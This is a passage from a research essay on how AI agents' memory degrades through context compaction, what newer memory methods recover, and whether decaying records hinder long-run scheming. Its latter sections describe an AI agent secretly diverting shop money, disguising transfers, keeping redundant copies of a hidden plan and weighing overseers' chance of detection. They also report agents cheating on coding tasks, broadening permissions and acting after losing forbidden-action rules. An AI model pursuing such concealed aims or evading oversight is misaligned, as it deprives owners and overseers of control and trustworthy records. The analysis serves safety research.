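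This evidence is also limited because companies choose which runs to publish. Anthropic built the models used in both Project Vend and the Bun port, and it employs the engineer who described the port. It did publish Claudius's losses and embarrassments, which makes Project Vend more informative about failure than most company reports. But a company has little reason to write up a port that its agents abandoned after a week, so the Bun result shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often.

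## Are better memory methods closing the gap?

The long runs that went well had tests, inventories or old code to check against. Many jobs have nothing like that, so researchers have also tried to improve the record itself. Most newer methods aim to reduce omissions and distortions during compaction. Others deal with false entries or with stored information that the agent fails to use. The tests of these methods are short compared with the six-week mug shop run, and usually consist of a single software repair or web search.

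### Training models to write summaries

A compactor normally gets no feedback on whether its summary helped. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. The model works on a coding task until its history nears a limit of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, then summarises the older part, keeps the last two exchanges word for word and continues. If the finished code passes its tests, training reinforces the summaries as well as the actions.

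Li, Hou and colleagues first measured how much it matters which model writes an agent's summaries. They had GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, attempt 200 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with those of an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The agent summarized its context only about once per task, so one summary was enough to produce the 6.5-point gap between the two Qwen models.

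They then trained two models and tested them on the same repairs and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. One version of the training gave the model practice working from summaries but did not train it to write them.

| Success with compaction | Flash, repairs | Flash, terminal | GLM-4.5-Air, repairs | GLM-4.5-Air, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
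| Before training | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained, except on summaries | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained, including summaries | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On repairs, most of the gain came from training the model to work from summaries, and training it to write them added less than two points. On the terminal tasks, nearly all the gain came from training it to write summaries. On repairs, GLM-4.7-Flash did about as well with the full training as it did when Qwen3.5-27B wrote its summaries.

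The fully trained model wrote longer and more specific summaries. Claude Opus 5 scored summaries from 79 repair tasks on a scale of 0 to 5, and the average was 3.52 for the fully trained model and 3.30 for a model trained without compaction. Scores from 0 to 2 made up 11.9% of the fully trained model's scores and 22.2% of the other model's. In one case, the model trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. After compaction, the agent went on debugging a fault that no longer existed.

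The tests allowed at most three compactions per task. GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of repairs with no compactions allowed, 65.3% with one and 66.4% with three, so most of the benefit came from the first. The training also needed about 11,000 automatically scored attempts, and a task like running a shop for six weeks could be repeated that many times only in a simulation.

### Matching what the agent would have done

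Success at the end of a long task is weak evidence about which summaries helped. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) evaluates each summary more directly, on the principle that a good summary leads the agent to act as it would have with its full history.

After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. The training software then has the same model calculate how likely each token of the agent's later actions would have been with the original history in view. Each token receives a weight of

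ln [ P(token | full history) / P(token | summary) ]

Suppose the shop's agent would pay Birch with probability 0.02 if it saw the full history, but 0.60 if it saw only the summary. If we treat the payment as a single token, its weight is ln(0.02 / 0.60), or about −3.4, so training makes the payment less likely. Training also penalises a summary according to how much the agent's predictions with the summary differ from its predictions with the full history, up to the next compaction. It uses both signals alongside the usual reward for finishing the task.

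Jiang, Brbic and Moor trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. They tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of the BrowseComp search benchmark, and on all 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Window and training | Search | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens with compaction, no training | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| 32,000 tokens with compaction, rewarded for success only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
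| 32,000 tokens with compaction, RECAP | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| 128,000 tokens without compaction, rewarded for success only | 63.8% | 55.5% |

The 4.3-point gain on repairs is larger than the variation between evaluation runs. The 4.6-point gain on search is less certain, because RECAP's search scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Penalising bad summaries without also training the later actions lowered the search score by 1.5 points and raised the repair score by 1.1, so the gains depended on doing both.

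The longer window still did better when both agents could use about 128,000 tokens in total. In *CompactionRL*, however, GLM-4.5-Air solved more repairs with trained compaction (66.4%) than after training with a 160,000-token window and no compaction (64.0%). But the compacting agent could use up to 320,000 tokens over four windows, and that extra room may explain part of its lead.

RECAP's search score stayed between 60% and 63% for windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The smallest window allows up to seven compactions within the same token total. Jiang, Brbic and Moor leave larger models and longer tasks to future work.

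Both methods can miss a rule that seldom applies. If Tuesday's summary drops the owner's $500 rule and no large order comes up before Wednesday's compaction, the agent acts the same way with or without the rule, and RECAP would find little divergence to penalise. RECAP also treats behaviour with the full history as correct, so if that history contains the false note about Alder, training would favour a summary that preserves the note's effect.

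### Choosing when to compact

A harness that compacts an agent's context at a fixed size can interrupt the agent's reasoning. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* describes a search whose answer, the Medusa mushroom, depended on four facts. The agent verified the facts, but compacting on a fixed schedule then erased them, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom".

The paper's method, SelfCompact, prompts the agent at regular intervals to decide whether to compact. Under a short checklist, the agent should compact when it has settled a sub-question or is close to an answer, and wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must quote evidence from its history to support its choice. The method requires no training.

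Three open-weight search agents answered 150 questions from each of three sets. The table shows average accuracy, with the cost per question in brackets.

| Model | No compaction | Compaction at 30% of the window | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

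Choosing when to compact added about five points for each model. SelfCompact had a higher token cost than fixed-interval compaction for two of the three models, although according to the abstract it matches or beats the fixed schedule "at a fraction of the token cost". The large savings are relative to never compacting.

The checklist matters more than letting the model choose when to compact. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time but had no checklist, its accuracy was 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed schedule.

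Badly timed summaries can reduce a model's accuracy. In an experiment on competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B, a small model, summarised its reasoning 12 times per problem on a fixed schedule. Of these summaries, 1,486 turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 1,009 did the reverse. If the harness could have skipped every summary when the current answer was already correct, accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.9%, compared with the 45.5% that SelfCompact reached.

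The researchers tested no frontier models and suggest these may recognise a good moment to compact without a checklist. They tested only maths and search, where a sub-question has a clear end. The shop's agent could compact after completing an order, but some of its tasks, such as waiting to see whether Birch delivers, stay open for weeks.

### Checking a summary before using it

Once a summary replaces an agent's history, the agent's later actions depend on the summary, so they can't reveal what it left out. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent keep working from its full history while the compactor writes the summary. The agent usually takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready, so those steps don't depend on it.

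A judge model then compares the summary with those steps to check whether it contains the facts the agent has just used and supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the harness fixes the specific fault before the agent starts using the summary.

In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. But the summary's instruction was "Remove the function from everywhere", and the agent broke the code. With the full history, the agent would have left the second file alone and started testing next. The judge could have caught the summary's error by comparing the two actions.

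Chen, Pan and colleagues tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, at three compaction thresholds each. It improved accuracy in every case, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. Runs also finished 11% to 40% sooner, because the agent no longer waited for the compactor. In a test on software repairs, running the compactor in the background without a judge saved most of this time but left accuracy almost unchanged, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check. Judges with only two or three billion parameters still produced most of that gain.

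A window of a few steps can work only if errors appear quickly. On BrowseComp, all the errors that changed the agent's course did so within two steps of compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% did so within three steps and 96% within six. But a lost fact has little time to matter during a single code repair. If the shop's summary dropped the warning about Birch, the next four steps would probably be about something else, so the judge would miss the loss. The code repair tests also used thresholds of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below those of most harnesses, so the losses that Slipstream recovered may be larger than usual.

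Source-judged compaction, described earlier, checks whether each entry has a source in the history, so it can't catch a missing fact. Slipstream could, but only if the agent needs that fact soon.

### Removing finished work without rewriting it

A harness can avoid distorting the history during compaction by deleting parts of it and leaving the rest unchanged. In *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the agent labels each stretch of its work, while it works, as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When it starts an action, it names the explorations that the action depends on.

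When the history exceeds a limit, ordinary code removes the oldest finished actions first, because their effects are already in external state. It removes an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it. Within each stretch, it deletes larger search results before smaller ones. It never deletes anything the user wrote.

Semenov and Dorofeev ran all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks one after another in a single session with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 80,000 tokens. The session processed more than 80 million tokens. The agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, averaged over five runs, compared with 68.40% for an agent that started a fresh session for each task. On three shorter sets of tasks, the two approaches differed by at most three points in either direction.

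Semenov and Dorofeev describe the result as an "effectively unbounded working horizon", but they acknowledge that the tasks were independent, so the agent could solve each one without remembering the others. A comparison agent that forgot everything between tasks scored the same. The experiment shows that a long, trimmed history did not interfere with new work, which matters given context rot, but it does not show that the agent could recall anything from the first task during the last.

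A small case study also compared the new method with ordinary compaction on sequences of tasks that built on earlier ones, running each sequence once with each method. Both versions completed three tasks on a drawing program and three on a database. On the Linux kernel, the agent first added a function that reports on running programs, then had to make its output available as a file. The agent using ordinary compaction had lost the structural details of its first task and had to explore the code again, while the agent using the new method still had them. But the agent using the new method got stuck in a loop on the fourth task and needed human help. The other agent also struggled with that task. The new method cost 23% less overall.

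Lowering the limit to about 50,000 tokens did not reduce accuracy on the main tests, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread code that the harness had removed. In those tests, the files were still available. In the shop, the harness would treat the payment to Birch as a finished action and delete it early, since the bank account records it. The warning that the mugs never came would survive only if the agent had put it in the description of an exploration. The harness would keep the owner's $500 rule word for word, along with every other message from the owner. Over enough months, those messages could reach the limit on their own.

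### Reminding the agent at the right moment

An agent can ignore information that is still in its context window. It may note a requirement early and then break it while fixing something else, or retry a command that already failed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. Their remedy, developed at Meta, is a second agent that watches the first and occasionally sends it a reminder.

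At fixed intervals, the second agent reads the task, the most recent steps and its own store of notes. It can add or delete notes about stable facts, such as a requirement or file path, and about what the first agent has tried. It also keeps an account of progress that the first agent never sees. It then writes a short reminder for the next step or writes nothing. Its instructions discourage giving general advice or repeating what is already visible.

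With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents must follow a company's rules. When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points. Sonnet may have gained more because it forgets more, or because a stronger model was helping it.

Experiments reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* help separate these explanations. Advice from a second agent that kept no notes helped in some areas and hurt in others, so the stronger model's judgement alone was not enough. Showing the first agent all the notes at every step did worse than selective reminders. The full system also outperformed search-based retrieval with Mem0.

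A reminder can help when an agent misses stored information because it has no reason to search for it. In the shop, a reminder might lead the second agent to connect "restock the blue mugs" with the $500 rule, if it had stored the rule and recognised that it applied. Pinning the rule would be more dependable, but a harness could not keep warnings about every supplier in view at once.

The second agent can also spread errors. According to The Decoder, most of the remaining failures involved poor calibration, such as being too confident in a speculative inference. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B in the same role made the first agent perform worse, though training recovered the lost performance. The tests consisted of separate tasks, so they don't show what happens to the second agent's notes after weeks of use.

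### Repairing false entries

Deleting a false entry can leave its effects behind. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) shows this with a question about the label on a button. The researchers planted the wrong label, "Add to Private Task", in three related entries: the raw evidence, an observation drawn from it and a short stored answer. Methods that deleted all three entries still did not recover the right answer. The paper's method traces which entries and actions depended on the error, replaces the entries with the correct label, "Attach to Private Task", and replays the affected steps.

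An agent can easily replay its steps when the task is to answer a question, but the shop's agent can't replay the five weeks of orders it placed while its memory listed Alder as closed.

The method also needs something to reveal the first error. Chen and colleagues, in their study of the false share, note that a detector trained to find planted content would have nothing to catch in their store, because after the planted starting entries, the agent wrote every false entry itself, in good faith. They also cite a study in which the best models noticed that a memory was no longer valid only about 55% of the time.

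The newer compaction methods and the reminder agent were not tested on errors that persisted because of the agent's own notes. The closest test of a remedy is the Anti-Persistence experiment by Wang and colleagues, but it used separate chores and shopping tasks rather than one continuing job.

### What developers build and advise

According to Chen, Pan and colleagues, Anthropic's developer guide recommends compacting well before the window is full, at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. A developer who followed this advice with a million-token window would use at most a tenth of it before compacting. Longer windows would then do little to reduce the number of compactions, although they would give the agent room to reread old material when needed.

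Claude Code also lets users trigger compaction when they choose. The developers' warnings described earlier are little help in measuring progress, because OpenAI's warning about Codex gives no figures and Google's account of context poisoning is about an older model.

At least one large model has been trained in compaction. Li, Hou and colleagues report that the training of the open-weight GLM-5.2 included *CompactionRL*. They don't compare GLM-5.2 with and without the method, so the evidence for it comes from two much smaller models.

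### Better models or better harnesses?

Slipstream and SelfCompact improved results without changing the model that did the task, so part of the damage from compaction comes from how harnesses do it. Their gains came on open-weight models that were often weak at the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, solved only 20% to 23% of the repairs without Slipstream. Frontier models lost little accuracy from frequent compaction in Belcak and colleagues' long tasks, so a better method has less to recover on similar tasks.

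To test whether newer models keep better records, researchers would need to change only the model and keep the tasks and harness fixed. The closest example is Liang and colleagues' study of growing permissions, in which agents working from their own notes acted unsafely far less often with newer Claude models than with older ones. The agents had no new memory method, so the improvement came from the models.

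It did not extend to every use of notes, since notes made Opus 4.8 cheat much more on coding tasks but barely affected the older Sonnet 4.6. The permissions experiment also used a single note, written in one session and read in the next, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would keep the owner's spending rule through 40 compactions.

### From a few compactions to forty

The tests differ in length and in what a lost item could affect.

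| Method | Longest test | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| *CompactionRL* | Three compactions in one coding task | Facts needed in a later task |
| *RECAP* | Up to seven compactions in one task | Larger models, rules that seldom apply |
| SelfCompact | One search or maths problem | Frontier models, work with no clear end |
| *Slipstream* | One search or repair | Errors that appear long after compaction |
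| Structured removal | 89 tasks in one session | Dependent tasks, apart from a small case study |
| Reminder agent | One terminal or customer service task | Notes kept over many sessions |

Broader evaluations have similar gaps. *Harness the Memory* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, lists several in its tests. They do not cover projects whose goals change, so that the agent has to revise earlier entries. They also leave out agents finding and repairing their own old errors over many sessions, and work designed so that later sessions depend on what the agent wrote in earlier ones. The shop's agent would have to handle all three.

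Most of these methods lower g, the chance per cycle that an item goes wrong in the earlier formula. If a method halved g from 0.05 to 0.025, about the same proportion by which *CompactionRL* reduced the share of low-scoring summaries, 64% of the record would be wrong after 40 compactions with no repair, instead of 87%. The wrong share would still reach 87% after 80 compactions. With a repair rate of 0.05 per cycle, the long-run wrong share would fall from 50% to 33%.

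Better summaries therefore keep a record accurate for longer, but a record that must last indefinitely also needs corrections from outside. The reminder agent came close to providing these in one customer service task. A customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's system listed him as a regular customer. Without reminders, the main agent believed him and granted compensation. The reminder agent told it to rely on the airline's system, which worked because the main agent had already looked up the customer's status. If the shop's notes said that Alder had closed and nobody had checked since, the reminder agent could only repeat the note.

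## Does a decaying record prevent a coherent long-run plan?

In some accounts of AI catastrophe, an agent spends weeks or months gaining trust, money and access while hiding its aim, then acts suddenly, only when people can no longer stop it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call it scheming when a model covertly pursues a goal its operators do not want. They point out that scheming becomes much more dangerous if the model can pursue its goal coherently over a long time.

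A small secret plan in the mug shop might run for six weeks. The agent opens a second bank account in week one, moves $15 a week into it, records the transfers as packaging, and gradually takes over the supplier contracts. If the agent forgets in week three why the account exists, it may close it or mention it in a report. Like the owner's plan for the shop, the secret plan needs an aim that stays the same and a record of the steps taken so far.

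Some researchers think agents' loss of coherence over long tasks is a real obstacle to secret plans. Others think the obstacle is weak or temporary. Decay may also itself be the danger, because an agent can gradually lose its rules while it keeps working, and people can lose control without any agent planning it.

### Do longer tasks make failures less systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make the best-known case for a brake. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

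error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when none of its error is consistent.

Suppose the shop's agent should order from Alder, and we rerun that decision ten times. If it picks Birch every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks Alder four times, Birch three times and a third supplier three times, the squared-error version of the measure gives 0.55.

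Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related behaviour. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still less consistent in the longer attempts, although average accuracy was similar.

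Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As size increased, the models improved faster at identifying the right destination than at following a long path there consistently.

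Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. For example, an agent in the shop with a secret savings plan might put money aside one week and spend it on gift wrap the next.

However, systematic failures can become more common even as their share of all failures shrinks. Suppose an agent fails 10% of short tasks and half of those failures are systematic. Systematic failures then occur in 5% of short tasks. If the agent fails 60% of long tasks and a fifth of those failures are systematic, they occur in 12% of long tasks.

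In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's presentation blurs the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". One of the paper's authors accepted part of this criticism in a comment and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also said the paper had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related to each other.

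That distinction matters for a long-run plan because the shop has only one run. Suppose ten copies of the agent each adopted a different secret aim and kept to it for six weeks. Their failures would vary widely across copies and so would count as incoherent, even though every copy had followed a coherent plan.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. The comparison within each question partly controls for difficulty, but results on science questions and single software repairs are weak evidence about a plan that lasts for weeks. Hägele and colleagues also note that systematic error could dominate if training rewards the wrong objective, because more capable models may pursue that objective more reliably.

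### Do agents drift from an assigned goal?

In goal-drift experiments, researchers give an agent one goal and measure whether its later actions still serve it. Arike and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, they instructed the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while emails and news stories pressed it to pursue profit. In another, they swapped the two goals.

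The main drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If 80% of its budget served the goal without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores over 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agents to pursue their assigned goal and ignore the other one removed most of the drift.

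In a harder test, the agent had to seek profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions without a reminder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds, which took more than 90,000 tokens. Its investment choices scored zero drift in all 240 runs of this kind, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold.

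Drift did not seem to come mainly from agents forgetting an instruction that was far back in the text. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length mostly reduced drift. When the history instead contained nonsense replies that appeared to come from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting that explanation were not statistically significant.

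In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the right goal.

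A history full of drift can therefore cause drift in a later session that would otherwise have behaved well. It can also keep an agent pursuing an old aim when the operator wants a new one. Menon and colleagues had each model seek profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In the shop, the agent might keep pursuing last month's aim because its history shows so much work towards it.

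Such habits may survive compaction, which can evidently leave out much of the text and still pass on the way an agent was working. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far coding assistants moved from their usual persona in long sessions. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the drift score changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as no real change. The study measured persona rather than goals, though.

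### What survives several hours of work?

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) comes closer to a real project. Its agents built 3D browser games from scratch over several hours, with around a thousand model calls and several compactions per build. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of every run. A model then judged whether each action still served the task and whether it followed the plan the agent had made before coding.

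| Agent | Actions serving the task, all builds | Serving the task, last quarter of large builds | Following the first plan, last quarter of large builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 96.2% | 98.6% |

The agents stayed focused on the game. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from its first plan were for work approved after the plan was written, so a strict comparison with that plan would count adaptation as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty and reports that measures of goal drift are still at an early stage and not standardised.

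The few real violations concerned instructions about how to work. For example, an agent started coding when the user had asked only for a plan. Excluding such violations raised Kimi K3's score from 96.1% to 99.3%. This resembles the earlier finding that rules disappear more easily than tasks, but compaction may not be the cause here, since Kimi K3's lowest score on the large builds, 84.5%, came in the first quarter.

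These results weaken the claim that agents cannot hold an aim over a long run. But the runs lasted only hours, and an agent can tell what it is making by looking at a half-built game. A plan to keep money from the owner would leave fewer such reminders.

### Can someone find a hidden plan?

The model keeps nothing between requests, so a hidden plan that depends on particular past steps needs a record somewhere. If the agent writes it in a summary, a notes file or a comment in shared code, people can read it. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a LessWrong post by a research fellow working with the UK AI Security Institute, argues that aims spreading from one AI system to another also have to pass through observable channels, which developers might learn to monitor.

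Early evidence suggested that models were also bad at concealment. According to METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent action.

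Secrecy also makes a record harder to use. A later session could easily follow the note "Keep the second account out of the weekly report", but the note would alarm the owner. "Handle account 2 as usual" looks harmless, but the next session may not know what "as usual" means, and a compactor may drop the note as trivial.

However, a harmlessly worded note can still have a harmful effect, as Liang and colleagues' permission notes showed. Someone also has to read the record, and according to the LessWrong post, developers do not monitor every channel and probably never will, because monitoring is expensive and some of the material is private or sensitive. OpenAI's agents coordinated through observable channels during their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, sharing exploits in code repositories and on public message boards.

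### An aim that needs no notes

The best argument that the brake is weak is that compaction does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If training had given the shop's agent a strong tendency to gather money, the agent could find the second account in the bank records in each new session and work out how to use it, without a note saying why the account existed.

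Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour moves back towards what it learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, followed by 12 requests. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. When the rule required GPT-5 mini to favour speed over repeated security checks, the model obeyed at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed.

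The rule stayed in the agent's standing instructions throughout, so a lost record did not cause the drift. The direction of the drift suggests that something other than random error drove the agent's behavior as the instruction's influence weakened. The effect differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule, though in another test Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy when the comments argued for more useful data. Each condition had only ten runs.

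These were ordinary preferences, such as a preference for secure code, so the experiment does not show that any model has a secret plan. Arike and colleagues tested only goals they had put in the agents' instructions. They recommend that later work study goals that models acquire in training, because those matter more for scheming.

An aim in the weights also doesn't specify the details of a plan. One session might open a second account while the next, reasoning from the same aim, tries to sell the owner's customer list. If each session chooses a different route, their work may never combine into progress toward the aim. The inconsistency between separate attempts that Hägele and colleagues measured is therefore more relevant here than it is to an agent with a good record of a single plan.

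External state can supply some of the missing details. The money stays in the second account whatever the summary contains, just as the finished code stayed in the repository during the Bun port. A later session can check the balance and continue from there. But the owner can also see the money unless the agent has hidden it, and if the agent has hidden it well, a later session may not find it either.

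Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that ambitious long-term goals are "sticky" because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, since more agents working towards the goal make success more likely. The agent could do this through shared code or, if it escaped its controls, by altering memory files and the instructions that other agents receive. If so, a model's lack of memory between requests is only a weak barrier to a long-run plan.

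Redwood Research's best example so far is a character trait that spread during use, not a plan. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research considers consistent hostile aims quite unlikely in current systems because the models are poor at long-term planning, stealth and reliable work. It agrees with Anthropic that these weaknesses limited the danger from Claude Mythos Preview, but expects them to stop being a barrier soon.

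Commercial pressure could also remove the limit that a decaying record puts on long-run plans. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* grants that incoherent AI systems would struggle to take over the world, but adds that they would also struggle to compete with coherent ones. The mug shop's owner, for example, would rather hire an agent that remembers what Birch did.

It is uncertain how strongly deployment favours lasting bad aims. One counterargument in the discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection in training. Most users would delete a memory file that made their agent hostile, if they noticed.

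### How much do copies protect a plan?

An agent can also protect its record by keeping copies. Suppose the secret plan involves ten commitments, such as which account to use and which story the agent told the owner, and fails if the agent loses any of them. If each commitment independently survives the run with probability 0.9, all ten survive with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose the agent keeps three independent copies of each commitment. It loses a commitment only if all three copies fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. All ten then survive with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. For n commitments with m copies each, the general formula is

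[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]ⁿ

where p is the chance that one copy survives.

The calculation depends heavily on the copies failing independently. If one compactor writes all three copies and tends to drop the same kind of item, the copies will fail together. Suppose each commitment has a 5% chance of being a kind the compactor always drops, which accounts for half of each copy's 10% risk of losing it.

| How the agent keeps the ten commitments | Chance that all ten survive |
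|---|---|
| One copy | 35% |
| Three copies that always fail together | 35% |
| Three copies with half the risk in common | 60% |
| Three independent copies | 99% |

Adding more copies cannot raise the 60% figure, because they would omit the same items. Having different models write the copies would help, and so would using ordinary software to save the original wording.

Copies also need regular repair to keep errors from accumulating. If each copy faces a 10% risk of loss at every compaction, rather than over the whole run, the shop's agent will almost certainly lose some of its commitments within 40 compactions, even with three copies. If software compares the copies after each compaction and restores anything missing, all ten commitments survive the 40 compactions about 67% of the time.

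Developers already build second copies into ordinary agents. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and keeps notes separate from the summary of its history. The agent can record constraints, decisions, corrections and unfinished work when they first come up, and replace a note when the facts change. *StateAct* (2026) describes a similar agent whose harness keeps a task checklist outside the history and shows it again at every turn, so the checklist survives compaction.

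These designs would give the mug shop's agent some protection against a bad summary. The copies would not be fully independent, because the same model may write the notes and choose what goes in the summary. But a note made on the day of Birch's failed delivery does not depend on a compactor including the failure in its summary a week later.

Keeping extra copies of a secret plan increases the risk of discovery. If an overseer has a 20% chance of finding each copy, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding at least one of three is about 49%. Having a different model write one of the copies would make that copy more independent, but it would also show the plan to a system that might report it.

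### Can people lose control without a plan?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI capabilities. As AI takes over more of the work in the economy and other social systems, those systems could become less responsive to people. Kulveit and colleagues think existing trends and incentives could produce this outcome, and that it could amount to an existential catastrophe.

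*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how such a process could also be gradual at first, with small disruptions weakening a society's ability to recover until one critical event causes a sudden catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford their basic needs. Many systems contribute, and none has to intend the result.

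Neither account depends on agents losing their memory, but lost rules would remove some of the points at which people still make decisions. Suppose 1,000 shops use agents that need the owner's approval for orders over $500. If each agent has a 5% chance of losing this rule at each compaction and a 20% chance of restoring it once lost, the repair formula gives about 200 shops operating without the rule at any time. Their owners would no longer be approving large orders, even though no agent had decided to take that power.

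These losses may not cancel out. A compactor can easily omit "ask the owner first", but it is less likely to invent such a rule. Liang and colleagues found that agents can also broaden a permission when they record it. Random errors in the record could therefore tend to give agents more freedom, even though no error is part of a plan.

The strongest measured support comes from Ying and colleagues' tests, in which agents often went ahead with a forbidden action after losing the rule against it. But those tests measured single actions, not a decline in human control over months or years.

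*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, one from Kulveit and colleagues and one from Kasirzadeh. It observes that such accounts assume technology progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Memory failures could interrupt that process. If the agent keeps paying Birch for mugs that never arrive, the owner will probably take back control of the orders.

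Decay could cause a gradual loss of control only if it erased rules while leaving the agent useful enough to keep. The measurements make this plausible, since an agent can lose a rule about approval and still order mugs just as well. But pinning stated rules prevented such violations in Chen's tests. Losing control this way therefore depends on operators not using this simple remedy, or never stating the rules.

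Pinning would not address the main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The owner could raise the limit from $500 to $5,000, and later remove it, because the agent usually makes good decisions. The owner would then have less influence over the shop, even though every record was accurate.

### Assigned projects and concealed aims

Most evidence on whether agents keep to a goal comes from projects that people assigned them. An agent with a concealed aim could use many of the same tools, but it would get much less help.

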